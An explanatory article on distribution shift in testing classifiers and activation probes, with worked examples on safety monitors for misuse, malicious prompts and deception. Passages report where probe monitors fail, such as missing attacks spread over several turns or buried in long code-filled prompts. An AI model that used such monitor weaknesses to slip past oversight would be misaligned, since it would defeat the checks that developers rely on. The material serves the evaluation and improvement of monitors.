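# What counts as genuine distribution shift when testing classifiers and probes

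## Classifiers, probes and the assumption behind a test score

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers train a classifier on and the data they test or use it on. A classifier is a function that assigns a label, or a score for a label, to an input. For example, a spam filter labels emails "spam" or "not spam" using a rule learned from emails that people have already sorted. The filter may work well on emails that resemble those and badly on others, so a claim that it "generalises" means little unless we know which other emails its developers tested it on.

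The same problem arises for the classifiers that companies run over conversations with large language models, for instance to flag requests for help with a cyber attack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers of this kind at Google DeepMind for the company's own model. They are probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input instead of the text.

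### From text to a score

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers that encodes what the network has computed about that token in context. These numbers are called activations. To build a probe, a developer chooses a layer and a token position, runs labelled texts through the base model (the language model whose activations the probe uses) and stores one vector *h* per text. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a study of detectors for malicious prompts, Fomin (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. He took the vector after the last of its 32 layers, at the final token of the user's message, just before the model begins its reply.

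Logistic regression then turns the vector into a score. The probe multiplies each number in *h* by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

The function σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)) maps *s* to a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as an estimated probability of the positive label. Training means choosing *w* and *b* so that these estimates fit the known labels. If *y* is +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, training minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−*ys*)) over the training set. Each example's term is near zero when *s* is large in magnitude and has the right sign, and it grows as *s* moves in the wrong direction. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception, trains its linear probes with this loss and keeps the base model frozen, so training changes only the probes' few parameters.

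Designs differ mainly in how they get from many tokens to one score. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a language model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They read a larger Llama model at layer 31 of 80 and compared six ways of combining the tokens. Using the last token alone consistently did poorly, and a learned weighted average over all tokens did best overall. But no single reading point is best on every dataset. When Fomin moved his probe's reading point from the end of the user's message to the end of the marker that opens the model's reply, accuracy rose from 43% to 65% on one attack dataset, HarmBench, and fell from 71% to 29% on another, llmail. A probe's test result is therefore specific to its base model, layer, way of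 reading the tokens and weights.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) first proposed probes as a tool for studying what the individual layers of a neural network contribute. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) formally defines a probe as a map from a model's intermediate representation of an input to some property of that input, such as a word's part of speech. A high score is evidence that the representation carries information about the property, though Belinkov warns that the base model may not use that information. Someone who runs a probe as a monitor instead wants the score to predict how often the probe will be right on text that nobody has labelled yet. Probes are attractive as monitors because they need little extra computation. The base model already computes the activations, and McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes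 use six orders of magnitude less computation than monitors that are themselves language models.

### Data splits and what they assume

A classifier can do very well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers divide their labelled data into three sets. They fit the weights on the training set. They use the validation set, or development set, to make other choices, such as which layer to read, when to stop training and what score should raise an alarm. They keep the test set for the final measurement, and it loses its value once anyone uses it to tune a choice. Kramár and colleagues, for example, trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, kept the version with the lowest error on validation data and reported that version's test error. Where labelled data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation. They cut the data into, say, five parts, train on four,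 test on the fifth and rotate until each part has served as the test set.

Often the division is random. The reasoning behind it treats every example as a draw from a joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*), which gives the probability of meeting input *x* together with label *y*. It covers both how often each kind of input turns up and which label goes with it, and covariate shift, label shift and concept shift are names for changes in different parts of it. The usual assumption is that examples are independent and identically distributed: they all come from the same *p*, and no draw affects another. For a classifier *f* that is fixed before the test begins, the share of errors on *n* test examples is then an unbiased estimate of the error rate to expect under *p*:

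(1/*n*) × (number of *i* with *f*(*xᵢ*) ≠ *yᵢ*) ≈ Pr[*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*], for (*x*, *y*) drawn from *p*

The standard error measures the likely size of the discrepancy. For an accuracy *a* on *n* test examples, it is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). A classifier that is right on 95% of 1,000 test examples has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, which falls to 0.07 with 100,000 examples. Both figures apply only to data from *p*. The derivation gives no guarantee about accuracy on another distribution *q*, and a larger test set from *p* only makes the estimate of accuracy on *p* more precise.

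A random split makes the assumption true by construction, because any quirk in how the data was collected ends up in both the training and test sets. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) measured how misleading this can be. One of their seven language tasks used a logistic-regression probe on BERT, an early language model from Google, to detect whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words in a sentence. The training sentences came from a corpus of books. The probe made about 80% fewer errors than random guessing would on sentences held out by a random split, but 45% fewer on sentences from a different corpus of books. If guessing is right half the time, that is a fall in accuracy from roughly 90% to 73% on the same task, with sentences that any user would expect the probe to handle.

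This gap varies across the other tasks, so it can't be corrected by subtracting a constant. For a classifier that sorted news headlines by genre, the error reduction fell only from 68% to 62% when the test data came from the most recent year.

### The metrics

The positive class is the one a detector is meant to catch. Accuracy is the share of all examples that the detector labels correctly. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of positive examples that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of negative examples that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. All of these depend on a threshold, the score above which the detector flags an example.

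AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (many papers write AUC), does without one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, and on a small test set one can count it by hand. Take two positive examples with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and two negative ones with 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a positive with a negative:

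| Positive | Negative | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | no |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | yes |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

Halving all four scores leaves their order unchanged, and so the AUROC too. But with a threshold of 0.5, the original scores gave a recall of 100% with one false alarm, while the halved scores give a recall of zero, since none of them reaches 0.5. This matters for shifted data, where a detector's scores may all rise or fall together. The AUROC can stay high while a threshold chosen on the old data stops working. AUROC also needs both classes. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) points out that the definition reduces to zero divided by zero when all examples are positive or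 all are negative. A test set of only attacks therefore needs accuracy or recall instead.

Fomin measured an effect in a safety detector that can be compared with the one Søgaard and colleagues found for word order. He pooled 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. Five-fold cross-validation, which puts prompts from every dataset in both the training and test sets, gave an AUROC of 0.996. Testing on each dataset after training on all the others (leave-one-dataset-out, or LODO) gave a pooled AUROC of 0.912. This means the detector ranked about one pair of malicious and harmless prompts in 250 in the wrong order under cross-validation, and about one in 11 under LODO.

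### Detectors for rare behaviour

The identical-distribution assumption is hard to satisfy when testing safety monitors, because the events they have to catch are rare. If one conversation in a thousand is positive, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. Precision also falls when positives are rare. McKenzie and colleagues' probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91, yet at a false positive rate of 1% the best one caught 43% of the high-stakes cases (the best language-model monitor caught 55%). Their test sets were half positive and half negative, so at these rates about 98% of the probe's flags are correct. Among 100,000 conversations with 100 positives, the same rates would produce 43 correct flags and 999 false ones, a precision of 4%, even though the probe would be just as good at telling the classes apart. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) concludes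 more generally that benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic, so a benchmark score that depends on precision is a poor guide to how a detector performs in deployment.

Checkervarty (2026) observes in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that labelled conversations are scarcest for the concepts people most want to monitor, so developers nearly always ask a language model to write them. A probe trained on these synthetic conversations faces distribution shift as soon as it is used on real traffic, and an in-distribution test measures only how well it handles more synthetic conversations.

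The resulting drop in performance varies. Checkervarty trained probes to recognise whether a reply follows the user's instruction, using 590 synthetic conversations. The prompt used to generate them defined the concept and gave one example, but did not describe the evaluation data. These probes had a mean AUROC of 0.71 on six evaluation sets, while probes of the same type trained on those sets' own data reached 0.98. So the activations contained the information, but the probes had not learned to use it from the synthetic data. McKenzie and colleagues also began with synthetic data and got much better results, but adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target datasets still improved their probes.

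So developers of monitors have good reason to test out of distribution, and many report that they do. However, the term is broad. Arjovsky (2021), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, calls a problem in-distribution if the process that generates the test examples is indistinguishable from the one that generated the training examples, and out-of-distribution otherwise. For a translation system trained on United Nations documents, a test on further UN documents is in-distribution, while a test on user requests is out-of-distribution if they differ statistically in any way. His other examples include users whose preferences change over time and self-driving cars that enter new cities.

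Under such a broad definition, "tested out of distribution" may mean a new month, population, format or task. McKenzie and colleagues apply the term to their evaluation data because people wrote them, whereas a language model wrote the training data, although they list one of the six evaluation datasets as synthetic too. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) uses honest and deceptive answers in eight styles, including pirate talk and Shakespearean English, as its shifted data. Kramár and colleagues include traffic from a different Google product and prompts hundreds of thousands of tokens long among their changes.

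Success on one of these changes may not carry over to another. Kramár and colleagues describe all their test sets as shifted from the training data, but a simple linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14% of the attacks in short prompts, 63% of those spread over several turns of conversation, and 99% of those in very long prompts full of code.

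## The formal kinds of distribution shift

There are two ways to split the joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) into the parts that define the kinds of shift:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*) · *p*(*x* | *y*)

The first product describes drawing an input and then its label. Here *p*(*x*) is how often each input turns up, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of each label given that input. The second product describes drawing a class and then an example of it, so *p*(*y*) is how common each class is, and *p*(*x* | *y*) is how likely each input is within that class. The two products are equal for every pair of input and label.

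### Four kinds of change

In covariate shift, *p*(*x*) changes and *p*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. "Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. Suppose a classifier flags messages that ask for medical advice. Most of its training messages are about colds, and most of the messages it receives in May are about hay fever, but whether a given message asks for advice does not depend on the month. Shimodaira introduced the term in 2000 for a difference in input density between the observed data and the data used for evaluation. In Storkey's 2009 definition, the data follow a model *p*(*y* | *x*)*p*(*x*) in which only *p*(*x*) changes. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) compares these and other definitions and adopts Storkey's, stating both conditions explicitly.

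In label shift, *p*(*y*) changes and *p*(*x* | *y*) stays the same. Suppose a classifier predicts whether patients have flu from their descriptions of their symptoms. Flu is more common in January than in June, but people who have it describe it in much the same words. Storkey called this prior probability shift, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues kept the term.

Concept shift changes the relation between input and label. In the usual case, *p*(*x*) stays the same and *p*(*y* | *x*) changes. For example, if a forum's moderators decide that insults aimed at politicians no longer count as abuse, some posts get a different correct label even though the mix of posts is the same. The older literature called this concept drift, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues renamed it to match the other kinds of shift. A mismatch between annotators can have the same effect. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models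 for Natural Language Processing*, gives the example of professional translators who follow slightly different conventions and so produce different reference translations of the same sentence.

Subpopulation shift needs a different notation, because it concerns groups within the data. If the training data mix *K* groups with distributions *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, then

training: *p* = α₁*p*₁ + … + αₖ*p*ₖ  test: *q* = β₁*p*₁ + … + βₖ*p*ₖ

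In a subpopulation shift, each group keeps its own distribution and only the groups' weights change, as when a classifier trained mostly on American reviews is tested on mostly British ones. Michel credits the term to Koh and colleagues (2020). This kind of shift overlaps with the others. New weights produce a covariate shift if the groups agree on the label of every text, and they also change *p*(*y* | *x*) if the groups disagree.

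### Why the direction of cause matters

This example shows how much the diagnosis depends on the choice of factorisation. Suppose half of all emails mention a prize, and 80% of those are spam, compared with 20% of the rest. The table gives the resulting probabilities and how three changes affect them. In the covariate shift, prize emails fall to a fifth of all emails. In the label shift, spam falls to a fifth of all emails. In the concept shift, many users sign up for a lottery newsletter that replaces some of the prize spam, so only 40% of prize emails are spam.

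| | Training | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of emails that mention a prize | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| P(spam, given a prize) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| P(spam, given no prize) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Share of emails that are spam | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| P(prize, given spam) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| P(prize, given not spam) | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

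The label shift also changes *p*(*y* | *x*), because the chance that a prize email is spam drops from 0.80 to 0.50. Someone who looked only at the first factorisation would see a change in both the inputs and their relation to the labels, although spam and honest email each look the same as before. Moreno-Torres and colleagues therefore tie the definitions to the direction of causation. They use the term covariate shift only for problems where the input determines the label, such as credit card fraud, where a user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Prior probability shift is their term for shifts in problems where the label determines the input, such as diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms.

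Text classifiers face both situations. Whether a message contains a threat depends on its words, so the label follows from the input. In lie detection, the author decides whether to lie before writing the message, so the label comes first and shapes the text.

The two shifts also affect different metrics. For a detector that flags every prize email, precision is the second row of the table and recall is the fifth. The covariate shift leaves precision at 80% and cuts recall to 50%, while the label shift lowers precision and leaves recall unchanged. For any fixed detector, recall and the false positive rate stay the same when only the class frequencies change, because each is computed within one class. AUROC also stays the same. McKenzie and colleagues' probe would lose precision on traffic with few positives because of label shift.

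Both factors can also change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention this case for completeness and consider it impossible to solve at present. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, call it full shift, but point out that it need not give any one input two different labels, so a model may still work without retraining. One of their examples is a translation system that moves to a new pair of languages. The two positions are compatible, because no method can correct an arbitrary change in both factors, but a particular change may leave enough in common between the training and test data for a classifier to work.

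### Seen and unseen inputs

Researchers have studied covariate shift more than the other kinds, partly because there is a correction for it. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of typed questions and 70% of dictated ones. Its test set is 80% typed, so its accuracy there is 90%. In use, 80% of the questions will be dictated. To estimate accuracy under the new distribution *q*, one multiplies each test example's result by the importance weight *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). Typed questions get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and dictated ones 0.8/0.2 = 4:

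0.8 × 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.70 = 0.75

The method works because *p*(*x*) · *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) = *q*(*x*), while *p*(*y* | *x*) is the same in the training data and the new data, so it needs no adjustment. Shimodaira applied such weights to the training loss, so that a classifier too simple to fit every input well would fit the inputs that are common in the new data. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe using the weights in cross-validation to get a nearly unbiased estimate of the error on the new data.

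In practice, the weights have to be estimated. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give the example of a lender that wants to predict which applicants will default. The lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves their loans, but it keeps the applications it rejects. It can therefore train a second classifier to predict approval from the application, and weight each approved applicant by one over the predicted probability of approval. If the lender approves a quarter of applicants of a certain kind, each one it approves gets a weight of 4, to represent that applicant and three similar ones it rejected.

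If the lender has a fixed rule that rejects everyone below a certain income, the approval probability for those people is zero. Their weight would be 1/0, and the lender has no repayment records from them to reweight. The same problem arises for any input with *p*(*x*) = 0 and *q*(*x*) > 0. Suppose 30% of the messages in use are in Welsh and the labelled data contain none. If the classifier is right on 90% of the other messages, its overall accuracy can be anywhere from 63% to 93%, depending on how it does on Welsh, and reweighting the existing examples can't narrow that range. The definition of covariate shift covers both cases like these, where developers have no relevant evidence, and cases where they have it in the wrong proportions. Subpopulation shift also includes both kinds, depending on whether every group in the test data was represented in training.

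In the wide range between these cases, weighting is possible in principle but unreliable. If 2 of 1,000 labelled examples belong to a kind that will make up half of the data in use, each gets a weight of 0.5/0.002 = 250, and half of the estimate depends on those two examples.

Conversations rarely repeat word for word, so nobody can estimate *p*(*x*) by counting. Practitioners have to compute weights from a coarser description of each text, such as its topic, its length or a vector of features. These weights are correct only if the labels depend on that description in the same way before and after the shift. This may not hold even when the texts themselves undergo only covariate shift.

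### Competing names

The terms above follow the usage that is now most common. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines covariate, label and concept shift as changes in *p*(*x*), *p*(*y*) and *p*(*y* | *x*), and Michel does the same. But Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in *p*(*y* | *x*) while *p*(*x*) stays the same, and note that others call this concept shift. Their scheme uses only the first factorisation and has no separate name for a change in how common the classes are. In their scheme, the label shift in the spam table would count as a full shift, because both the share of prize emails and the chance that a prize email is spam have changed.

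The strength of a claim that a detector is "robust to label shift" depends on which sense is meant. In the common sense, it may be a claim about AUROC that is true of every fixed detector. In the other sense it is a strong claim, since a change in *p*(*y* | *x*) can make performance arbitrarily bad. Michel notes that the general definition of distribution shift allows a test set with all the labels reversed, on which a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 would score 0.1. Hupkes and colleagues also count a change of task as label shift, because the same sentence can then have a different correct label.

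*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept" or "semantic" shift in a third sense, mainly for the appearance of classes that were absent from training, as when a classifier trained on dogs and cats is given a fox. Its formal definition is a change in *p*(*y* | *x*), whether or not *p*(*x*) also changes. That definition also covers relabelling dogs as cats, which is a different problem from the appearance of a new class.

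Researchers have long defined these terms inconsistently. In their 2012 review, Moreno-Torres, Chawla and colleagues collected definitions of covariate shift, including one by Cieslak and Chawla under which *p*(*y* | *x*) changes, the opposite of the usual meaning. They also found two definitions in a single paper that were not equivalent. When reading a result, it is safest to ignore the name and check which probabilities the researchers held fixed.

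### Kinds and causes

We can also classify shifts by what causes them. Michel calls this classification "causal" and the classification by factors "mechanistic". His main examples of causes are the passage of time and biased sampling. In one well-known case, researchers asked crowd workers to write sentences that contradicted a given sentence. The workers often added "not" or "never", and models trained on the results learned to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. These models failed on pairs where the first sentence implied a negated second sentence.

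Moreno-Torres and colleagues insist that causes are not themselves kinds of shift, because one cause can lead to several. Their analysis of sample selection shows how. Imagine a company that can afford to label only some of its conversations:

- If it picks them at random, there is no shift.
- If it picks only the English ones, the choice depends on the input, and covariate shift can follow.
- If it picks extra abusive ones to have enough positives, the choice depends on the label, and label shift can follow.
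- If it picks those that users reported, the choice probably depends on both, since users report some kinds of abuse more readily than others. Any of the three can follow, alone or together.

Adversaries may also alter any part of the distribution, for example when spammers rewrite their messages to get past a filter.

Classifying a shift by its cause is useful because the cause is often easy to see and can suggest a remedy. For example, Michel suggests that if the cause is time, developers could try to predict how word meanings will drift and add suitable training data in advance. Which corrections are valid depends on which factors changed, but this is harder to establish. Developers can detect a change in *p*(*x*) using unlabelled data from the new distribution, but to check that *p*(*y* | *x*) has stayed the same they need new labels, which they often don't have.

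### From text to features

All of these definitions depend on what counts as the input. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. If the input is the phrase alone, moving from one product to the other changes *p*(*y* | *x*), which is a concept shift. If the input also states the product, each phrase-and-product pair keeps its label, and the shift becomes a covariate shift. Adding or removing input information can thus turn one kind of shift into another.

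A probe's input, the vector *h*, can hold less information than the text *x*. The relation the probe has to learn is

*p*(*y* | *h*) = Σₓ *p*(*y* | *x*) · *p*(*x* | *h*)

The sum runs over all texts with the same *h*. The first factor is the label probability for each text, which covariate shift does not change. The second is that text's share among the texts with this *h*, which depends on *p*(*x*), and covariate shift changes *p*(*x*). So if *h* merges texts with different labels, a pure covariate shift in the text can be a concept shift in the features.

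"Kill the process" is an ordinary remark about computers, and "kill him" is a threat. Suppose *h* records only that a text contains the word "kill". In the training data, 90% of these texts are threats and 10% are about processes, so *p*(threat | *h*) is 0.9 and a probe should flag them. On a programming site the proportions are reversed, so *p*(threat | *h*) is 0.1 and flagging these texts is wrong nine times out of ten, even though both phrases keep the same labels.

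Importance weighting on the features doesn't help here. If "kill" is equally common at both sites, *q*(*h*)/*p*(*h*) = 1 and the weights change nothing. A monitor that compares unlabelled activations from the two sites would find no difference either. Weights computed on the texts would work. Weighting "kill the process" by 0.9/0.1 = 9 and "kill him" by 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 would bring *p*(threat | *h*) in the reweighted training data down to 0.1. But computing these weights requires the information that *h* has lost.

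A label shift in the text is also a label shift in the features. If *p*(*x* | *y*) stays the same for every text *x*, then so does *p*(*h* | *y*), because it is the sum of *p*(*x* | *y*) over the texts with features *h*.

In a real language model, the activations for the two phrases will almost certainly differ, and a probe could in principle tell them apart. However, a linear probe reduces the whole vector to a single score *s*, and the same derivation holds with *s* in place of *h*. The probe's output cannot distinguish texts with the same score. If the training data contain few harmless uses of "kill", training does little to make the probe use whatever part of *h* separates the two phrases. Checkervarty's probes show that a probe can miss information present in the activations. The same change in the text can therefore leave one probe's scores as reliable as before and make another's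 misleading, even when both read the same base model.

### What varies in the world

Researchers more often describe their test data as coming from a later period, another population or a different style of writing. Temporal, demographic and stylistic shift are names for what varies in the world, and they leave open which probabilities change. Each can take any of the forms above, as these invented cases show:

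| | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | A new phone comes out and reviews of it replace reviews of the old one | Flu becomes more common in winter, and patients describe it as before | Moderators change their definition of abuse |
| Demographic | More users write in a dialect that was rare in training | A clinic takes on patients who have flu more often but describe it in the same way | A word that is a slur from outsiders is friendly among members of the group |
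| Stylistic | Users switch from full sentences to abbreviations with the same meaning | Scams are more formal than messages from friends, so a wave of scams makes the inbox more formal | "This is sick" is a complaint in formal writing and praise in slang |

Subpopulation shift can accompany any of the nine, since the training data may already include all the periods, populations or styles, but in different proportions. Two test sets that both come from "a later year" can therefore pose different problems. If only the frequency of flu has changed, a detector's AUROC does not change, but new rules on abuse may require new labels and a new probe.

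## What makes a shift genuine

*Explanation Shift* (2023), a paper on how changed data affect a model, defines out-of-distribution data as broadly as Arjovsky does, requiring only that the new inputs follow a different distribution from the training inputs. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise this standard definition, which they call "difference-in-distribution". They warn that people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on out-of-distribution data in general.

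The definition excludes very little. Monday's emails and Tuesday's emails differ slightly in what they mention, and a large enough sample of each would prove it, but a spam filter that works on both has not achieved much. The definition also leaves open how large the difference is and what the new data still have in common with the old. If *p* is the training distribution and *q* the new one, then

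error under *q* = measured error on a test set from *p* + (error under *p* − measured error) + (error under *q* − error under *p*)

More test data from *p* tends to reduce only the sampling error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, argues that low error on the training distribution implies low error on a new distribution only if the two are related in some way. A useful description of a shift must specify that relation.

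### Types of out-of-distribution data

Farquhar and Gal distinguish four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. The names suggest different relations between the old data and the new. For a classifier that sorts a company's emails into complaints and thank-yous, plausible examples would be:

- Transformed: the same emails after a program has added typing errors.
- Related: complaints and thank-yous sent to a different company.
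- Complement: emails that are neither, such as job applications.
- Synthetic: emails that a researcher assembles from templates.

Success on one type of shift is weak evidence of success on the others. A classifier may correctly label emails with typing errors and still depend on the names of the first company's products, which appear in every transformed email. Neither of the two labels is correct for a job application, so accuracy on the complement data is undefined, and the best the classifier can do is abstain.

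ImageNet-C is a transformed dataset made by applying artificial corruptions to ImageNet photographs. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, 2023) gives it as an example where the images change but their labels stay the same. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes synthetic datasets that researchers simulate from a causal graph. The researchers choose which inputs have a stable relation to the label and which have a spurious one, then use an "environment" variable to change the distribution. They know exactly what has shifted, but the same shift may not occur in practice.

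Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide shifts in text by which features change. Background features are independent of the label, and semantic features are not. In their notation, a background feature φ_b satisfies

*p*(φ_b | *y*) = *p*(φ_b) for every label *y*

Reviewers of films and books use much the same words of praise, such as "best" and "beautifully", but film reviewers write "movie" where book reviewers write "book". If the label is whether the reviewer was pleased, this difference is mostly background shift. Arora and colleagues' main example of semantic shift is a class that was absent from training, such as a request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system. Both kinds of shift can happen at once, and they classify each case by the more prominent change.

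Their definition refers to the true distribution, which a dataset may not match. In general, email length might have nothing to do with whether customers are pleased, but it could still predict this well in a training set where most of the complaints came from a web form with a word limit. Length is then a shortcut, and testing on ordinary emails changes a feature the classifier has learned to treat as semantic.

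### Generalising and rejecting

A classifier generalises to an unusual input if it labels it correctly, whereas an out-of-distribution detector is meant to flag the input as unusual so that the system can refuse to answer or pass it to a person. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction at the outset. A classifier trained on cats and dogs can generalise to a cartoon of a cat because "cat" is one of its labels, but it has no correct label for an aeroplane, so it can only be wrong or abstain.

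The two goals can conflict. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to tell positive from negative film reviews in a dataset called SST-2. They then tested whether its confidence could be used to distinguish Yelp business reviews from the film reviews. This worked barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.575. But the classifier labelled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, against 93.8% of the film reviews, so its confidence on the Yelp reviews was justified. A system that rejected them as unfamiliar would have discarded mostly correct answers.

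A claim that a monitor "handles out-of-distribution data" can mean that it labels such data correctly or that it flags them as unfamiliar. These abilities need different test sets. Images of aeroplanes can test whether a cat-and-dog classifier abstains when it should, but they can't measure its accuracy.

### Five conditions

These distinctions suggest five conditions for calling a test evidence of generalisation under distribution shift. They are a synthesis and not an established standard.

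1. The labels answer the same question as before.
2. The researchers name the factor that varies, and it also differs between the training data and the intended use.
3. The training data do not already cover the new values of that factor.
4. The researchers measure the difference instead of inferring it from a dataset's name.
5. A competent reader can still work out the correct label from the input.

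No classifier could be expected to succeed if the question has changed or the input no longer determines the answer, so failure on such a test is weak evidence of a flaw in the classifier. Success is also weak evidence of generalization if the difference between the training and test data is irrelevant to the intended use, already familiar from training, or never measured. Pirate talk, for example, is not evidence about a monitor for business emails because it is irrelevant to the monitor's intended use, although it may be useful for finding out what a probe responds to.

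The fourth condition is needed because researchers often treat a change of dataset as enough to make a shift genuine. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, criticise this practice in work on detection and recommend differences that are meaningful for a specified context, such as object recognition. Two datasets may draw on the same website, and one dataset may contain populations that differ more from each other than they do from another dataset.

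Coverage is a matter of degree. If 1% of the training emails contain typos, a test set made up entirely of emails with typos is a subpopulation shift with some coverage. The number of training emails with typos is more informative than whether there are any.

The next table applies the conditions to five cases.

| Change | Same question? | Relevant factor? | New to the training data? | How to measure it | Label recoverable? |
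|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random split | Yes | None | No | No difference to find beyond chance | Yes |
| Typing errors | Yes | If users make more of them | If the training text is clean | Share of misspelt words | Usually |
| New language | Yes | If users write in it | If the training data lack it | Share of texts in each language | Yes, by someone who reads it |
| New type of harmful request | Depends on the definition of "harmful" | If such requests are likely | After a search for similar cases | Share of requests of that type | If the definition covers it |
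| Revised labelling guideline | No | Yes | Yes | Disagreement between old and new labels | Only with the new guideline |

Repeating a test on new random splits of the same data doesn't make it a test of distribution shift. Typing errors count as genuine shift more often than one might expect, because language models write most synthetic training data and rarely misspell words. They stop being a valid test when an error destroys the evidence for the original label. For example, one wrong letter turns "I will kill him" into "I will bill him", which a human reader would also label harmless.

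Translating a test set into a new language satisfies the first condition only if the translation preserves whatever the label depends on. A literal translation of "break a leg" may turn good wishes into a threat. The correct label then changes, and copying the old one introduces an error into the test set.

New types of harmful request are the hardest case. Suppose developers train a probe on requests for help with weapons and fraud, then test it on requests for help with stalking. If annotators labeled the training data under a written policy that also covers stalking, the definition of harmful is the same and the type of request is new. If they were labeling only weapons and fraud requests as positive, a stalking request would correctly have been labeled negative in training, and the test has changed the definition. The two training sets could have identical texts and labels, so the difference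 lies in what the developers meant the labels to record. They should write that down before they see the test results.

Li and colleagues call a shift "semantic" only when it introduces classes that did not exist in training, so the model cannot give a correct label. In the stalking example, a classifier that labels the type of harm faces a semantic shift when stalking first appears, but one that has only the labels "harmful" and "harmless" does not, because one of them is correct.

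### Why a changed question is different

The first condition excludes some cases of concept shift, such as when a platform revises its rules, because a fixed classifier cannot be expected to follow the change without new labels or some statement of the new rule. Such a change is still as genuine as any other, and developers should look for it, since a detector that keeps applying the old rules will cause real trouble.

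Suppose a guideline reverses the correct label for a share *d* of posts, and everything else stays the same. A fixed classifier gives each post the same label as before. If it was right on a share *a* of the affected posts, it is now right on 1 − *a* of them, so its overall accuracy changes by

*d* × (1 − 2*a*)

With *d* = 10% and *a* = 95%, accuracy falls by 9 percentage points. A classifier that had been guessing on those posts, with *a* = 50%, would show no drop. The drop grows with how much the rule changed and how well the classifier had learned the old rule, and neither is a weakness in generalisation.

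Concept shift can also occur when the question stays the same but the input leaves out something the answer depends on. For example, the right answer for "it doesn't run" depends on the product, which the input doesn't name. The first condition then holds but the fifth fails, and adding the product's name to the input fixes the test.

The same repair sometimes works when a guideline is revised. Feng and colleagues, whose benchmark is introduced below, tried one method in which a language model receives a written set of principles and scores how well a conversation complies with them, from 0 to 100. If someone edits the principles, the model's input changes, so this monitor could in theory follow the new rule. A probe with fixed weights that reads only the conversation has no access to the edit.

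### Measuring the difference

A direct way to measure the difference between a training set and a test set is to train a classifier to tell them apart. This involves mixing equal numbers of inputs from each set, labeling each input by its source, training on part of the mixture and computing the AUROC on the rest. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier found no usable difference, although a stronger classifier might. An AUROC near 1 means the classifier can nearly always tell which set an input came from. Fomin's study of malicious prompts includes a related classifier that identifies which dataset a prompt comes from.

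If the classifier outputs a well-calibrated probability *c*(*x*) that an input comes from the test set, that probability also provides the importance weight:

*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) = *c*(*x*)/(1 − *c*(*x*))

An input with *c* = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with *c* = 0.999 gets a weight of 999. So when the two sets are almost perfectly separable, reweighting the old data won't give a usable estimate of performance on the new data, at least with the features the classifier used.

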